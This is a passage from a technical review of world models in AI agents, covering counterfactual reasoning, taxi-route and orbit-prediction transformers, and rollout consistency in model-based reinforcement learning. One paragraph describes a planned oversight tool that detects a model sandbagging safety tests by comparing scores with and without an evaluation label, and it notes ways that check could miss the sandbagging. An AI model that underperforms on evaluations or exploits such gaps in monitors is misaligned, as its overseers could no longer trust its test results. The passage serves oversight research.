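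Lu and colleagues also argue that no realistic agent is equally competent everywhere. They therefore test each transition separately, and accept an estimate only if the agent does well on the goals that depend on that transition. In a maze with 625 states, an agent could reliably fetch a key and open a door when both lay on transitions that had passed the test. When the researchers placed a pen and paper on transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck in loops. The test requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so researchers can use it to find where an agent's knowledge is reliable, but not to learn much about an environment they don't understand.

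Even if an agent performs perfectly in one setting, we may not be able to predict how it will act in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each affects patients' blood pressure and recovery. Treatment A works for 60 percent of patients and treatment B for 40 percent. The system then has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level.

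Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit everything observed so far. In one, treatment A would now work for 80 percent of patients and treatment B for 20 percent. In the other, A would work for 40 percent and B for 80 percent. The system's past behaviour is consistent with both models, so nobody can use it to predict which treatment the system will choose. In other cases, past behaviour does rule out some choices, especially when the new condition was already common in the old setting.

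Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that if an agent makes nearly optimal decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment, those decisions reveal an approximate causal model. The model specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. To recover it, a tester asks what the agent would do under a mix of two changes, one made with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, and finds the value of q at which the agent's best decision changes.

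*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, illustrates the intuition behind the result with a thermostat, which reaches its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. An agent that kept succeeding after someone rewired those mechanisms would need to keep track of what each one does. The theorem covers only single decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying an image. The tester must know the agent's objective and can recover only the variables that matter to it.

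Adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues point out that if two variables change within the same time step, the transition probabilities usually don't show which one affects the other. An agent can plan perfectly in a familiar environment without knowing which variable affects the other.

### Counterfactual questions in three steps

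Running an explicit world model forwards answers an interventional question, though the answer is only as good as the model's match to the real environment. A counterfactual question is harder because it concerns a particular case whose outcome is already known. Answering it takes three steps:

1. Use what happened to infer the hidden circumstances of the case.
2. Change the action and leave those circumstances as they were.
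3. Predict the outcome again.

A robot has to cross a yard that has a 0.2 chance of being icy, and it can't see the ice. If it moves fast, it slips with probability 0.9 if the yard is icy and 0.1 if it isn't. If it moves slowly, it slips with probability 0.3 if the yard is icy and never if it isn't. The interventional question is how likely the robot is to slip if it moves slowly, and the answer is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

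Now suppose that the robot moved fast and slipped. Would it have slipped if it had moved slowly? The first step is to work out how likely it is that there was ice:

P(ice | fast, slipped) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The second step changes the speed and keeps the probability of ice at 0.69. The third step predicts a slip with probability 0.69 × 0.3, or about 0.21. This is more than three times the general figure of 0.06 because the slip was evidence of ice. Someone planning tomorrow's crossing needs the general figure, while someone investigating the accident needs 0.21.

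The first step is to reason from an outcome back to its causes. The work on running models backwards showed that this is easier in some world models than in others.

### What transition probabilities leave open

The figure of 0.21 also assumes that only the presence of ice carries over to the slow robot's crossing, and that all other chance factors are drawn again. But ice varies, and a patch that made the fast robot slip may be worse than average. If a slow robot slips only on patches where a fast one would also slip, then it would have slipped in one third (0.3/0.9) of the icy crossings where the fast robot slipped, and the answer rises to about 0.23. If the patches that make slow robots slip overlap as little as possible with those that make fast ones slip, the answer falls to about 0.15.

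All of these possibilities give the same transition probabilities, even to someone who can see the ice. No experiment on the yard can decide between them, because the robot can't cross the same patch at the same moment at two speeds. The range is narrow in this example, but in others it can run from impossible to certain. Suppose that each of two buttons lights a lamp half the time. A hidden coin toss might decide whether both buttons would work, or it might decide which one would work. If someone presses the left button and the lamp lights, the right button would certainly have worked in the first case and certainly not in the second.

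A structural causal model removes this ambiguity by specifying how each variable is determined. In the definition Bellot and colleagues use, each variable is a fixed function of other variables and hidden ones, so all the randomness comes from the hidden ones. An analyst infers what they can about the hidden variables, changes the action and recalculates. However, two structural models can predict the same results for every possible experiment but give different answers to a counterfactual, so choosing between them requires other information, such as knowledge of the physics. Richens and colleagues accept that a recovered world model supports counterfactuals only with "additional structural assumptions".

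If a learned world model generates outcomes at random, an analyst could rerun it with a different action and the same random numbers and get a definite answer. But that answer might change if a programmer changed how the model turns random numbers into outcomes, even if all its probabilities stayed the same. A frictionless pendulum avoids this problem because its state and the torque fully determine what happens next, so a model that predicts the pendulum correctly can also answer counterfactual questions about it.

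### Explaining an agent's behaviour to people

Comparing an agent's action with an alternative can also help people understand why the agent acted as it did. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II. People supply a diagram of which variables in the game affect which others, and the system learns those effects from data. When someone asks why the agent did not take another action, the system compares that action's expected consequences with those of the action the agent took. In a study with 120 participants, people who received these explanations predicted the agent's behaviour better than people who received other kinds.

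Another method changes the situation instead of the action. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues showed people Atari game images with small changes that would have made the agent act differently. Participants without machine learning expertise were better at identifying a flawed agent when given these images than when given similar images from the real game or no explanation.

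These studies are good evidence that what-if explanations are useful to people, but weaker evidence that the explanations describe how the agent reached its decisions. The StarCraft explanations came from a causal model of the game, which the agent may not have used. In the Atari study, a generative network produced the altered images, so a misleading image could result from a flaw in that network.

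### Training one model to answer questions about another

Researchers can train a network to predict an agent instead of designing explanations by hand. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) described a network that observed agents' behaviour and predicted what they would do next. An extended version also predicted what the agents would report about their surroundings, and it learned that agents with a narrower field of view were more likely to have false beliefs. But, as with the theorems, it could learn only what the agents' behaviour revealed. Agents that saw a 9 × 9 area behaved almost exactly like those that saw a 7 × 7 area, so the network had little basis for telling them apart.

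Transluce, a research organisation that develops tools for overseeing AI systems, plans to do something similar for modern AI models. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes an "oversight assistant" that would answer questions about another AI system, the subject model, such as whether it deliberately underperforms in safety tests. The assistant would be a learned world model whose environment is the subject model. Changing the subject model's prompt, retraining it or altering its internal activity would count as an action, and reading its outputs or internal activity would count as an observation.

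Each question is written as a short Python program. To look for deliberate underperformance, for example, the program generates 20 tasks of a certain kind and gives each to the subject model with and without a label marking it as a safety evaluation. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 10, and the program checks whether the average score was more than 1.5 points lower with the label. The assistant has to propose kinds of task for which the program finds such a drop.

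Transluce would first train the assistant on a large number of such programs, many based on existing research papers. The assistant would see some of a program's outputs and predict the others. Running the program gives the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. Transluce would then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and finally train the assistant to turn questions in ordinary language into programs.

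A person could check the assistant's answers in the same way, by running the program, without understanding how either model works inside. Some counterfactual questions would also be easier to settle than those about the icy yard. An investigator can switch off the subject model's random sampling and run the same prompt twice, changing one sentence the second time, so that any difference between the two runs is due to that sentence.

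Running a program shows that its output is correct, but not that it measures what the person wanted to know. If the subject model doesn't treat the label as true, or the scoring model scores inaccurately, the test could miss deliberate underperformance. Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that this kind of program can express any well-defined question about oversight. Even if that is true, someone still has to think of the right question and recognise whether the program expresses it.

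## Whether there is a coherent world inside the model

Probing or questioning a network produces answers even if those answers don't fit together. The network might predict well by using many separate rules of thumb, each reliable in some situations, that don't form one consistent picture of its environment. An analyst could then read many facts from the network even though it contained no world model. In 2025, the Quanta Magazine article took this view of generative AI, describing what such systems learn as "bags of heuristics".

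Researchers have examined this question closely in two settings where they know the true world exactly: the streets of Manhattan and the orbits of planets. In each, one group found that models made excellent predictions without having learned a coherent picture of the world, and another group later investigated why.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. They wrote each route as a sequence containing the origin, the destination and then one compass direction per street, such as N or SW. They trained three transformers to predict the next item in these sequences without giving them a map. One learned from shortest routes, another from nearly shortest routes, and the third from random walks, which wander before reaching the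 destination.

By the usual tests, all three had learned the streets. The turn they ranked highest was almost always legal, and linear probes could read the taxi's current intersection with 91 to 99 percent accuracy. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97 percent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argued that legal next moves are weak evidence of a coherent world model. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random without tracking the board makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. A tester may have to look many moves ahead to tell two positions apart.

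Their tests therefore compare whole continuations. Let C(s) be the set of continuations that a network allows after the route s, where "allows" means that it gives every turn a probability of at least 1 percent. If two routes, s₁ and s₂, end at the same intersection and have the same destination, then a network with a true map should satisfy

C(s₁) = C(s₂)

because the way the taxi arrived makes no difference to where it can go. This is the compression test. The distinction test uses routes that end in different situations, and checks whether the network allows the continuations that are possible from one but not from the other.

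The networks trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes did badly on both tests, with compression scores of 0.10 and 0.05 out of 1. The network trained on random walks was almost perfect at distinction but scored only 0.50 on compression, so half the time it treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a generated route could not be explained otherwise. Some streets on the resulting map ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and others would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors could not account for this, because a map reconstructed from true routes with random errors added at the same rate stayed much closer to Manhattan. The researchers concluded that their networks were "very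 far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

In practice, this made navigation fragile. In one experiment the researchers replaced some of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones, as a road closure might. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid trips fell from 99 to 69 percent when they replaced 1 percent of turns, and to 8 percent when they replaced 10 percent. The network trained on random walks still completed 97 percent of trips when random turns replaced half of its choices. It struggled only when three quarters were replaced, completing 74 percent of trips with random turns and 51 percent when each replacement was the legal turn it ranked lowest. Quanta's article nonetheless treats the first network's collapse as typical, and it describes replacing 1 percent of turns as blocking 1 percent of the streets.

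### Inside the taxi network

A network's outputs can't show whether its errors come from a wrong map or from failing to track its position on a correct one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity to try to tell which explanation is right.

For each intersection, they first averaged the network's activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave 4,516 directions, one per intersection. For 99.6 percent of intersections, the direction closest to the network's activity on new rides correctly identified the taxi's position at least 90 percent of the time.

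To test whether the network used these directions, Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but needed different turns to reach it. While the taxi was at one of them, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activity and added the other's. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the network then predicted the correct turn for the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 percent of trials when they used the directions of random intersections.

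A map must record where each street leads as well as which intersections exist. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for one intersection into the network, supplied a move, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6 percent of the 8,934 streets they tested and was in the top five for 93.3 percent. A separate set of probes, which predicted the next intersection from the network's activity on ordinary rides, was right 89.2 percent of the time at intersections left out of training. These results are evidence that the network contains something like a transition model, although nobody designed it to have one.

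The network works out the taxi's current position from its own earlier estimates rather than recomputing it from the whole list of turns. When the researchers erased the position information from all earlier steps of a ride of about 30 moves, the accuracy of reading the current position fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Keeping the last six positions restored it to 91.7 percent.

Choosing a route involves another mechanism, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They found a plane in the network's activity in which the angle gives the direction from the taxi to its destination, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set this angle by hand, the taxi went in the direction they chose. When they removed the compass, more than 99 percent of moves were still legal, but the share of trips that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 percent.

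The compass complicates the idea that the network contains a map. A navigation app searches its map for a good route before the journey starts, but Beckmann and colleagues describe a simpler process in which the position signal favours legal turns and the compass favours turns towards the destination. A sceptic could fairly call this a rule of thumb, although it relies on an accurate record of the streets.

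### Why it still makes illegal turns

Ninety percent of the variation in the 4,516 directions lies in 244 of the network's 1,600 dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Each intersection's direction is about 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's, so activity that represents only one intersection also gives a reading of about 0.67 for that neighbour. The true position still stands out when its signal is strong. When that signal weakens and other intersections' directions become more active, the wrong intersection can dominate, and the network predicts a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position.

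Many such slips are harmless because the network tends to represent intersections that have the same legal turns with similar directions. When it confuses two of these intersections, it often still makes a legal move, and it can then use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake.

Vafa and colleagues tested the network in situations where its position signal is weak. The trips they used to reconstruct its map had a median distance of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with 9 in training. States in which the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination accounted for 57 percent of the illegal turns. These states made up only 5.4 percent of states on these trips, and 0.1 percent on ordinary rides.

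Beckmann and colleagues also challenge what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including 94 that had failed the test, the network's activity at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers moved only the destination for the same pairs of 12-move routes, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to 4 moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. If the network had failed to recognise that two routes led to the same place, it should have failed for nearby destinations too.

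### What the repairs prove

If the map is accurate and the errors come from the position signal, strengthening that signal should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues strengthened it by adding the direction representing the true intersection to the network's activity after every turn.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Long trips without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
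| Trips completed despite forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The repair prevented about two thirds of the failures on long trips, so the weak signal was a major cause of the illegal turns that produced the strange map. But it prevented less than a quarter of the failures in the detour test. Some of the remaining failures may have persisted because the repair acted at only one layer and with a fixed strength, but the experiment doesn't show that errors in tracking position explain all of them.

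The researchers also worked out the true position themselves and supplied it to the network, which lacked it. The repair therefore shows that the rest of the network can use a correct position well, but not that the network could have found it. Each intersection's direction also carries information about which turns are legal there, so adding it would have reduced illegal turns even if the network held only a list of legal turns for each intersection, with no record of where the streets lead. The evidence for a connected map comes from the street tests rather than the repair.

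Interference between overlapping directions only partly explains the errors. In 29 percent of the illegal turns on long trips, the direction for the strongest wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the direction for the true one. Beckmann and colleagues attribute these cases to a more general corruption of the position signal. Tighter packing also does not always lead to more errors. Among three networks trained on random walks, the one with the most tightly packed intersections lost track of its position least often, at 0.24 percent of steps, compared with 1.52 percent for the network in the main study.

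### How training changes the map

The evidence for a map applies to the network trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the other two networks from the original study and found much less evidence of one. The table combines their results with those of Vafa and colleagues.

| Training routes | Top-ranked turns that are legal | Valid trips with 1% random detours | Intersections read reliably | Next intersection found by probes |
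|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 69% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Nearly shortest | nearly 100% | 52% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

Only one of the three networks has an internal map that holds up under the stricter tests, although all three look identical on the easiest one. For the other two, the original conclusion still looks broadly right, although both also have a working representation of direction. Shortest routes teach a network less because they rarely use some streets and never double back, so it can predict them without learning how the whole city connects.

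The measurements also depend on the method. For the network trained on shortest routes, a trained probe read the position with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 54 percent for the averaged directions. But the averaged directions worked better for teleporting the taxi, succeeding in 35.5 percent of trials, while the probe's directions succeeded in 20.5 percent. An analyst who used only the probe would have thought this network's map was much better than it was.

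The training objective also matters. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that ordinary transformers have little need to summarise their current state, because they can look up any earlier item in the sequence. They added a small transition model and trained it with the transformer so that the transformer's next latent state would be predictable from its current one and the next move.

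On the same random walks, the extra objective raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. When random turns replaced three quarters of the network's choices, 95 percent of trips were valid, up from 85 percent without the objective. The reconstructed map still had a few false streets, most of them short. When Beckmann and colleagues probed the two networks, they could identify the next intersection 94.8 percent of the time with the extra objective and 81.9 percent without it. In the harder detour test from the 2024 study, which forces the legal turn that the network ranks lowest, the two networks did almost equally well, completing 78.5 and 77.5 percent of trips.

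### Planetary orbits and the inductive bias probe

Physical laws are a harder case than a street map, which is a finite list of places and connections, because one short equation has to cover situations that no one has listed. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had also learned the law of gravity that explains them. The training data were 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of positions of the sun and its planets, and the network predicted later positions with an R² above 0.9999. Accurate prediction alone doesn't show that it learned gravity, since Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very accurately by fitting ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity.

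*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* introduces the inductive bias probe, which tests how a network generalises from very little data instead of examining its internal activity. The paper argues that several different descriptions of the world may be decodable from the same activity, and that a probe of that activity can't show which of them the network will rely on in a new situation.

One of their simpler examples shows how it works. An agent moves left or right along a line of five positions, or stays where it is, and a network learns to predict its moves. The researchers then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled move sequences. They repeat this 100 times with different labels. If the network represents the agent's position, two sequences that end in the same place should receive the same label, even if the moves were different.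 Two scores summarise the result:

R = P(same prediction | same position)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different positions)

R is high if the network treats equivalent sequences alike, and D is high if it distinguishes different positions. A network that always output 1 would have a perfect R but a D of zero. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer that always made legal moves on the line scored only 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D. An LSTM, an older kind of network that must carry its memory from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

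For planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the orbit network to predict simple functions of this state, and compared them with a model that received the true state. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

They then tested gravity itself. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and the sun as

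F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network to predict this force and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the model that had the true state. A simpler version, with only two bodies of similar mass, gave another wrong formula.

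Formulas such as the cosine of a cosine show that the fine-tuned network's force predictions were poor and followed no common rule. They are not evidence that the network contains such laws, because symbolic regression returns some formula for almost any set of numbers. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network behaves "as if" it used different laws for different samples.

### Kepler's model and Newton's

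*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined which training choices had kept the network from learning Newton's law, starting with how it received positions. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers, so the network had to learn during training which bins were close together. In the finished network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. The network could hardly learn how force depends on distance without representing distance accurately.

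Experiments with a simple oscillating point showed how this depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate. Using the coordinates directly avoids this problem, but small errors build up along a rollout until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding a little noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the best settings for each method, direct coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every dataset size they tried.

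Even then the network did not become Newtonian. What made the difference was how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, linear probes read the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, while the force variables reached only about 0.9. With just two positions, the results reversed, and the force variables reached about 0.999. The physics suggests why. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

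r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) − GM r(t)/‖r(t)‖³ × Δt²

where r is now the planet's position as seen from the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network that has only two positions can make good use of this rule. One that has 100 can fit an ellipse instead, and in these experiments the longer history gave the more accurate predictions.

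An ellipse is a compact and coherent description of an orbit, and a test that looked only for forces would have missed it. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only world models that an analyst proposes. Failing to find Newton's force law therefore leaves open whether the network has a different model or a loose set of rules.

Liu and colleagues do not settle which of these was true of the original network, because they found the ellipses in networks they had trained themselves on a simpler task. Each planet orbited a sun of fixed mass alone, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the networks never had to learn how it depends on mass. They also used probes rather than interventions, so they showed that the networks encoded forces or ellipses, but not that the networks used them. The original network predicted orbits almost perfectly despite the blurred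 coordinates, so its later layers may have recovered distances that a linear probe of the input could not. Liu and colleagues accept that the map might be stored in a nonlinear form.

### What each side would accept

Part of the disagreement is over definitions. For Vafa and colleagues in 2024, a network has recovered a world only if the sequences it allows are exactly the valid ones. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a standard that concerns the inside of the network. Let w be the state of the world, x the data it produces and f₁ the first part of the network. The network contains a world model if some simple function g satisfies

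g(f₁(x)) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, such as the taxi's position. To rule out trivial cases, they add that no equally simple function should be able to read this description from x directly. They don't accept accurate behaviour as sufficient, because a program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly from a stored table of move sequences. The random-walk network meets this standard and fails the behavioural one. But the standard covers only the current state, so a network could meet it without representing what any action would do.

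A network can also contain both rules and a map. Linear probes can read the board from Othello-GPT, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) identifies neurons in it that follow simple rules. The orbit study found that Othello networks tend to group together boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. They treat this grouping as a shortcut that replaces the true state. The taxi network groups intersections in the same way, but it still tells almost all of them apart. When Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through training, it first learned which turns were legal and later learned to distinguish individual intersections. Some networks that seem to rely on shortcuts may therefore be only partly trained.

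There is less evidence about language models. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in a set but scored only 0.21 on compression, often giving different answers about what two equivalent descriptions allowed. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that models partially recovered a world model after fine-tuning on carefully chosen planning data. The taxi network result is not yet enough to infer that a large language model also has a sound map behind its inconsistent answers.

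Those who think a network learns rules of thumb rather than a map would change their minds only if it applied its knowledge to new tasks, by using one law for every solar system or handling detours it had never met. Those who think it learns a map look for internal states that match the world's structure and, when edited, change the network's behaviour in the expected way. They would accept failure on that test as evidence against a map, as in the networks trained on shortest routes.

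Researchers could test whether the network trained on random walks has one map of Manhattan or separate rules for different routes. They could give every intersection a random label, fine-tune copies of the network on a few labelled routes, and check whether other routes to the same intersections receive the same labels. If the network has one map but sometimes encodes its position wrongly, the labels should disagree mainly where the position signal is weak. If it depends on separate rules, they should disagree even where the signal is strong.

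## Whether what-if answers match the real environment

A model that represents the present coherently may still answer what-if questions badly, because it also has to predict what an action will change. Researchers can test this directly in an explicit world model by taking the same actions in the environment and in a rollout, then comparing the results. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly in simulators that gave them the true outcome.

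### Faithful dynamics and latent rollout consistency

Faithful dynamics, the property that predicting in latent space agrees with encoding the real outcome, can be written as

f(h(observations up to time t), a(t)) = h(observations up to time t+1)

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also require that two different physical states never share a latent state before they call a whole world model faithful. Without this condition, a collapsed encoder would pass perfectly.

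In October 2026 they introduced latent rollout consistency, or LRC, to measure how far a model falls short. They encode the start of a recorded episode and roll the model forward with the recorded actions, giving it no further observations. After H steps they compare the predicted latent state, ẑ(H), with the one the encoder computes from the real recording, z(H). Across 1,000 episodes,

LRC(H) = R²(z(H), ẑ(H))

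The score is a percentage. Because each model has its own latent space, the researchers also decoded the predictions into positions and velocities and scored those. The two scores agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

Probes can't replace this measurement. One demonstration gave a planner the exact equations for a pole on a cart, then added random errors to every predicted step. The errors didn't affect the encoder, so probes still read each state perfectly, but LRC and reward fell together.

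### High reward from poor rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple tasks. In Pendulum the agent swings a pole upright and balances it, in CartPole it does the same by moving a cart, and in Reacher it brings the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. Some versions of each model learned from camera images, and others from exact positions and velocities.

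With exact inputs, the CartPole rollouts were good. After 30 steps, LRC was 82 percent for DreamerV3, 83 percent for TD-MPC2 and 99.9 percent for LeWorldModel. With images, the rollouts went wrong within a fraction of a second of simulated time, yet DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards. One version of TD-MPC2, which received a single image and the true velocities, scored 865 points on CartPole, close to the 878 scored by the version with exact inputs, but its LRC after 30 steps was 5 percent. These rollouts used random actions, which might have taken the models into unfamiliar states, but the conclusion held when each model's own controller chose the actions.

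TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor rollouts because its controller plans only three steps ahead and relies on a learned estimate of long-run value for everything later. The researchers removed the learned reward, value and policy parts and planned with the transition model alone. Given a long enough planning horizon, the versions with exact inputs still scored about 900 on Pendulum and CartPole, but the image versions reached only about 550 and 400. On Reacher, where planning one step ahead is enough, the image version did as well as the one with exact inputs. Answering a long what-if question also relies on the transition model without the parts that normally compensate for its errors.

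LeWorldModel has no such parts. Its image version had an LRC of 97 percent after ten steps on CartPole, but swinging the pole up takes much longer than that. The image version scored 151 points, compared with 757 for the version with exact inputs.

The researchers also tested a large TD-MPC2 model that its developers had trained on 30 tasks. Across those tasks, reward and 30-step LRC were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.11). On most of the tasks with a walking robot, the model earned nearly the maximum reward but had an LRC close to zero. The model received exact states, so image input can't explain the low LRC. LRC tended to be lower for bodies with more variables to track.

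### Velocity as a weak point

The image models' main failure was in capturing velocity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider expressed probe errors as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7 percent and differed little between images and exact inputs. Velocity errors were between 3 and 22 percent and were much higher for the image models. When the researchers gave the CartPole encoders the true velocities as well as images, TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC rose from 30 to 81 percent and LeWorldModel's from 97 to 99.6 percent, but DreamerV3 did not improve.

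Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, trace part of the problem to LeWorldModel's training target, the encoding of one future frame. A single sharp image doesn't show motion, so an encoder of any size can't recover velocity from it. In four released LeWorldModel networks, linear probes read positions with an R² of about 0.95 but did no better than chance on velocities.

They also tested one of these networks, which predicts how a T-shaped block moves when pushed, on pairs of situations with identical current images but opposite velocities. The real outcomes ended up more than 230 pixels apart. The predicted outcomes were less than 1 percent as far apart, and the direction of the difference was right about half the time. The test was somewhat unfair because the network had learned from data with the simulator's strong damping on, and the researchers had to switch it off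 to let objects coast. Several frames together do reveal velocity, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider read it from three consecutive latent states of their own LeWorldModel networks with an error of about 10 percent. The single-frame target therefore makes velocity harder to learn but doesn't always remove it.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding to the latent state a second list of numbers, computed from the differences between consecutive encodings, and training the model to predict both lists. On a pendulum task that required stopping at a goal, this reduced the final distance from the goal by 55 percent. People could also read the velocity separately, from the second list. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) describes another remedy, which adds training objectives that tie the latent states to a robot's logged joint angles and the changes in them.

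Missing velocities are only part of the explanation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also gave LeWorldModel the exact state of the cart and pole after passing it through layers of reversible mixing. The model solved the task with one layer but failed with two or three, although no information was missing. In principle, reversible mixing need not make predictions worse, but in practice it made the dynamics much harder to learn.

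### Auditing the effect of an action

LRC scores the whole latent state, but a what-if question is usually about one quantity and how much an action would change it. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, designed an audit for such questions in August 2026. Its main test used Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The quantity was the speed of the robot's torso after five steps, and the interventions were six variations in the motor commands. The audit asks three questions in order:

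1. Can a probe read the current speed from the latent states of real observations?
2. Can a probe read the real effect of a changed command from the encoded real outcome?
3. Does the model's own rollout predict that effect?

Vakalis interprets the answer to the last question only if the answers to the others are yes, since otherwise a bad score might be due to the probe. The table gives R² values for three groups of models that met this condition. PreJEPA predicts how actions change the output of a large pretrained vision network, and Finger Spin is a task in which a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge. A negative value in the last column means that predicting no effect from the change in command would have been more accurate.

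| Task and model | Current quantity | Effect, read from real outcomes | Effect, predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 networks) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.3 to −3.4 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 networks) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 networks) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

The LeWorldModel networks on Cheetah represented the current speed fairly well but got the effects of actions badly wrong. The probe recovered only 13 to 20 percent of the variation in those effects even from real outcomes, but its weakness alone would not explain why the same probe did so much worse on the predicted outcomes.

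The networks had not simply lost track of the action. When a command changed, the predicted change in the whole latent state pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. The part of it that encoded speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Vakalis calls this rotation with excess gain. A rough calculation shows that it accounts for the scores. If Δ is the real effect and Δ̂ the predicted one, then

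R² = 1 − Σ(Δ̂ − Δ)² / ΣΔ²

When the predicted effects are unrelated to the real ones and g times as large, the fraction is about 1 + g², so R² is about −g². For g between 1.7 and 2.6, R² ranges from about −2.9 to −6.8. Speed accounts for only a small part of the latent state, so a measure of overall similarity would not have revealed the fault.

Testing ordinary forecasts would also have missed the problem. On a cruder measure, which scored forecasts of the robot's motion rather than the effects of changed commands, LeWorldModel's error was less than half that of TD-MPC2. A running robot's speed a moment from now depends largely on its current speed, so a model can forecast it well and still be wrong about how the motors affect it.

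The other groups had milder faults. PreJEPA shrank the effects almost to zero instead of rotating them, and only one of the three networks on Finger Spin did worse than predicting no effect. But for all 11 networks in the table, the same probe read outcomes less accurately from the network's predictions than from the real outcomes. Vakalis found no pattern that would justify ranking the architectures, because the results varied with the task, the training run and the situations tested.

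Vakalis also compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah. The models with larger errors on the cruder measure earned less reward (rank correlation −0.90), though all five predicted reward about equally well. This is compatible with finding no correlation across the 30 tasks, because that analysis compared tasks rather than models. But five networks from one developer are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

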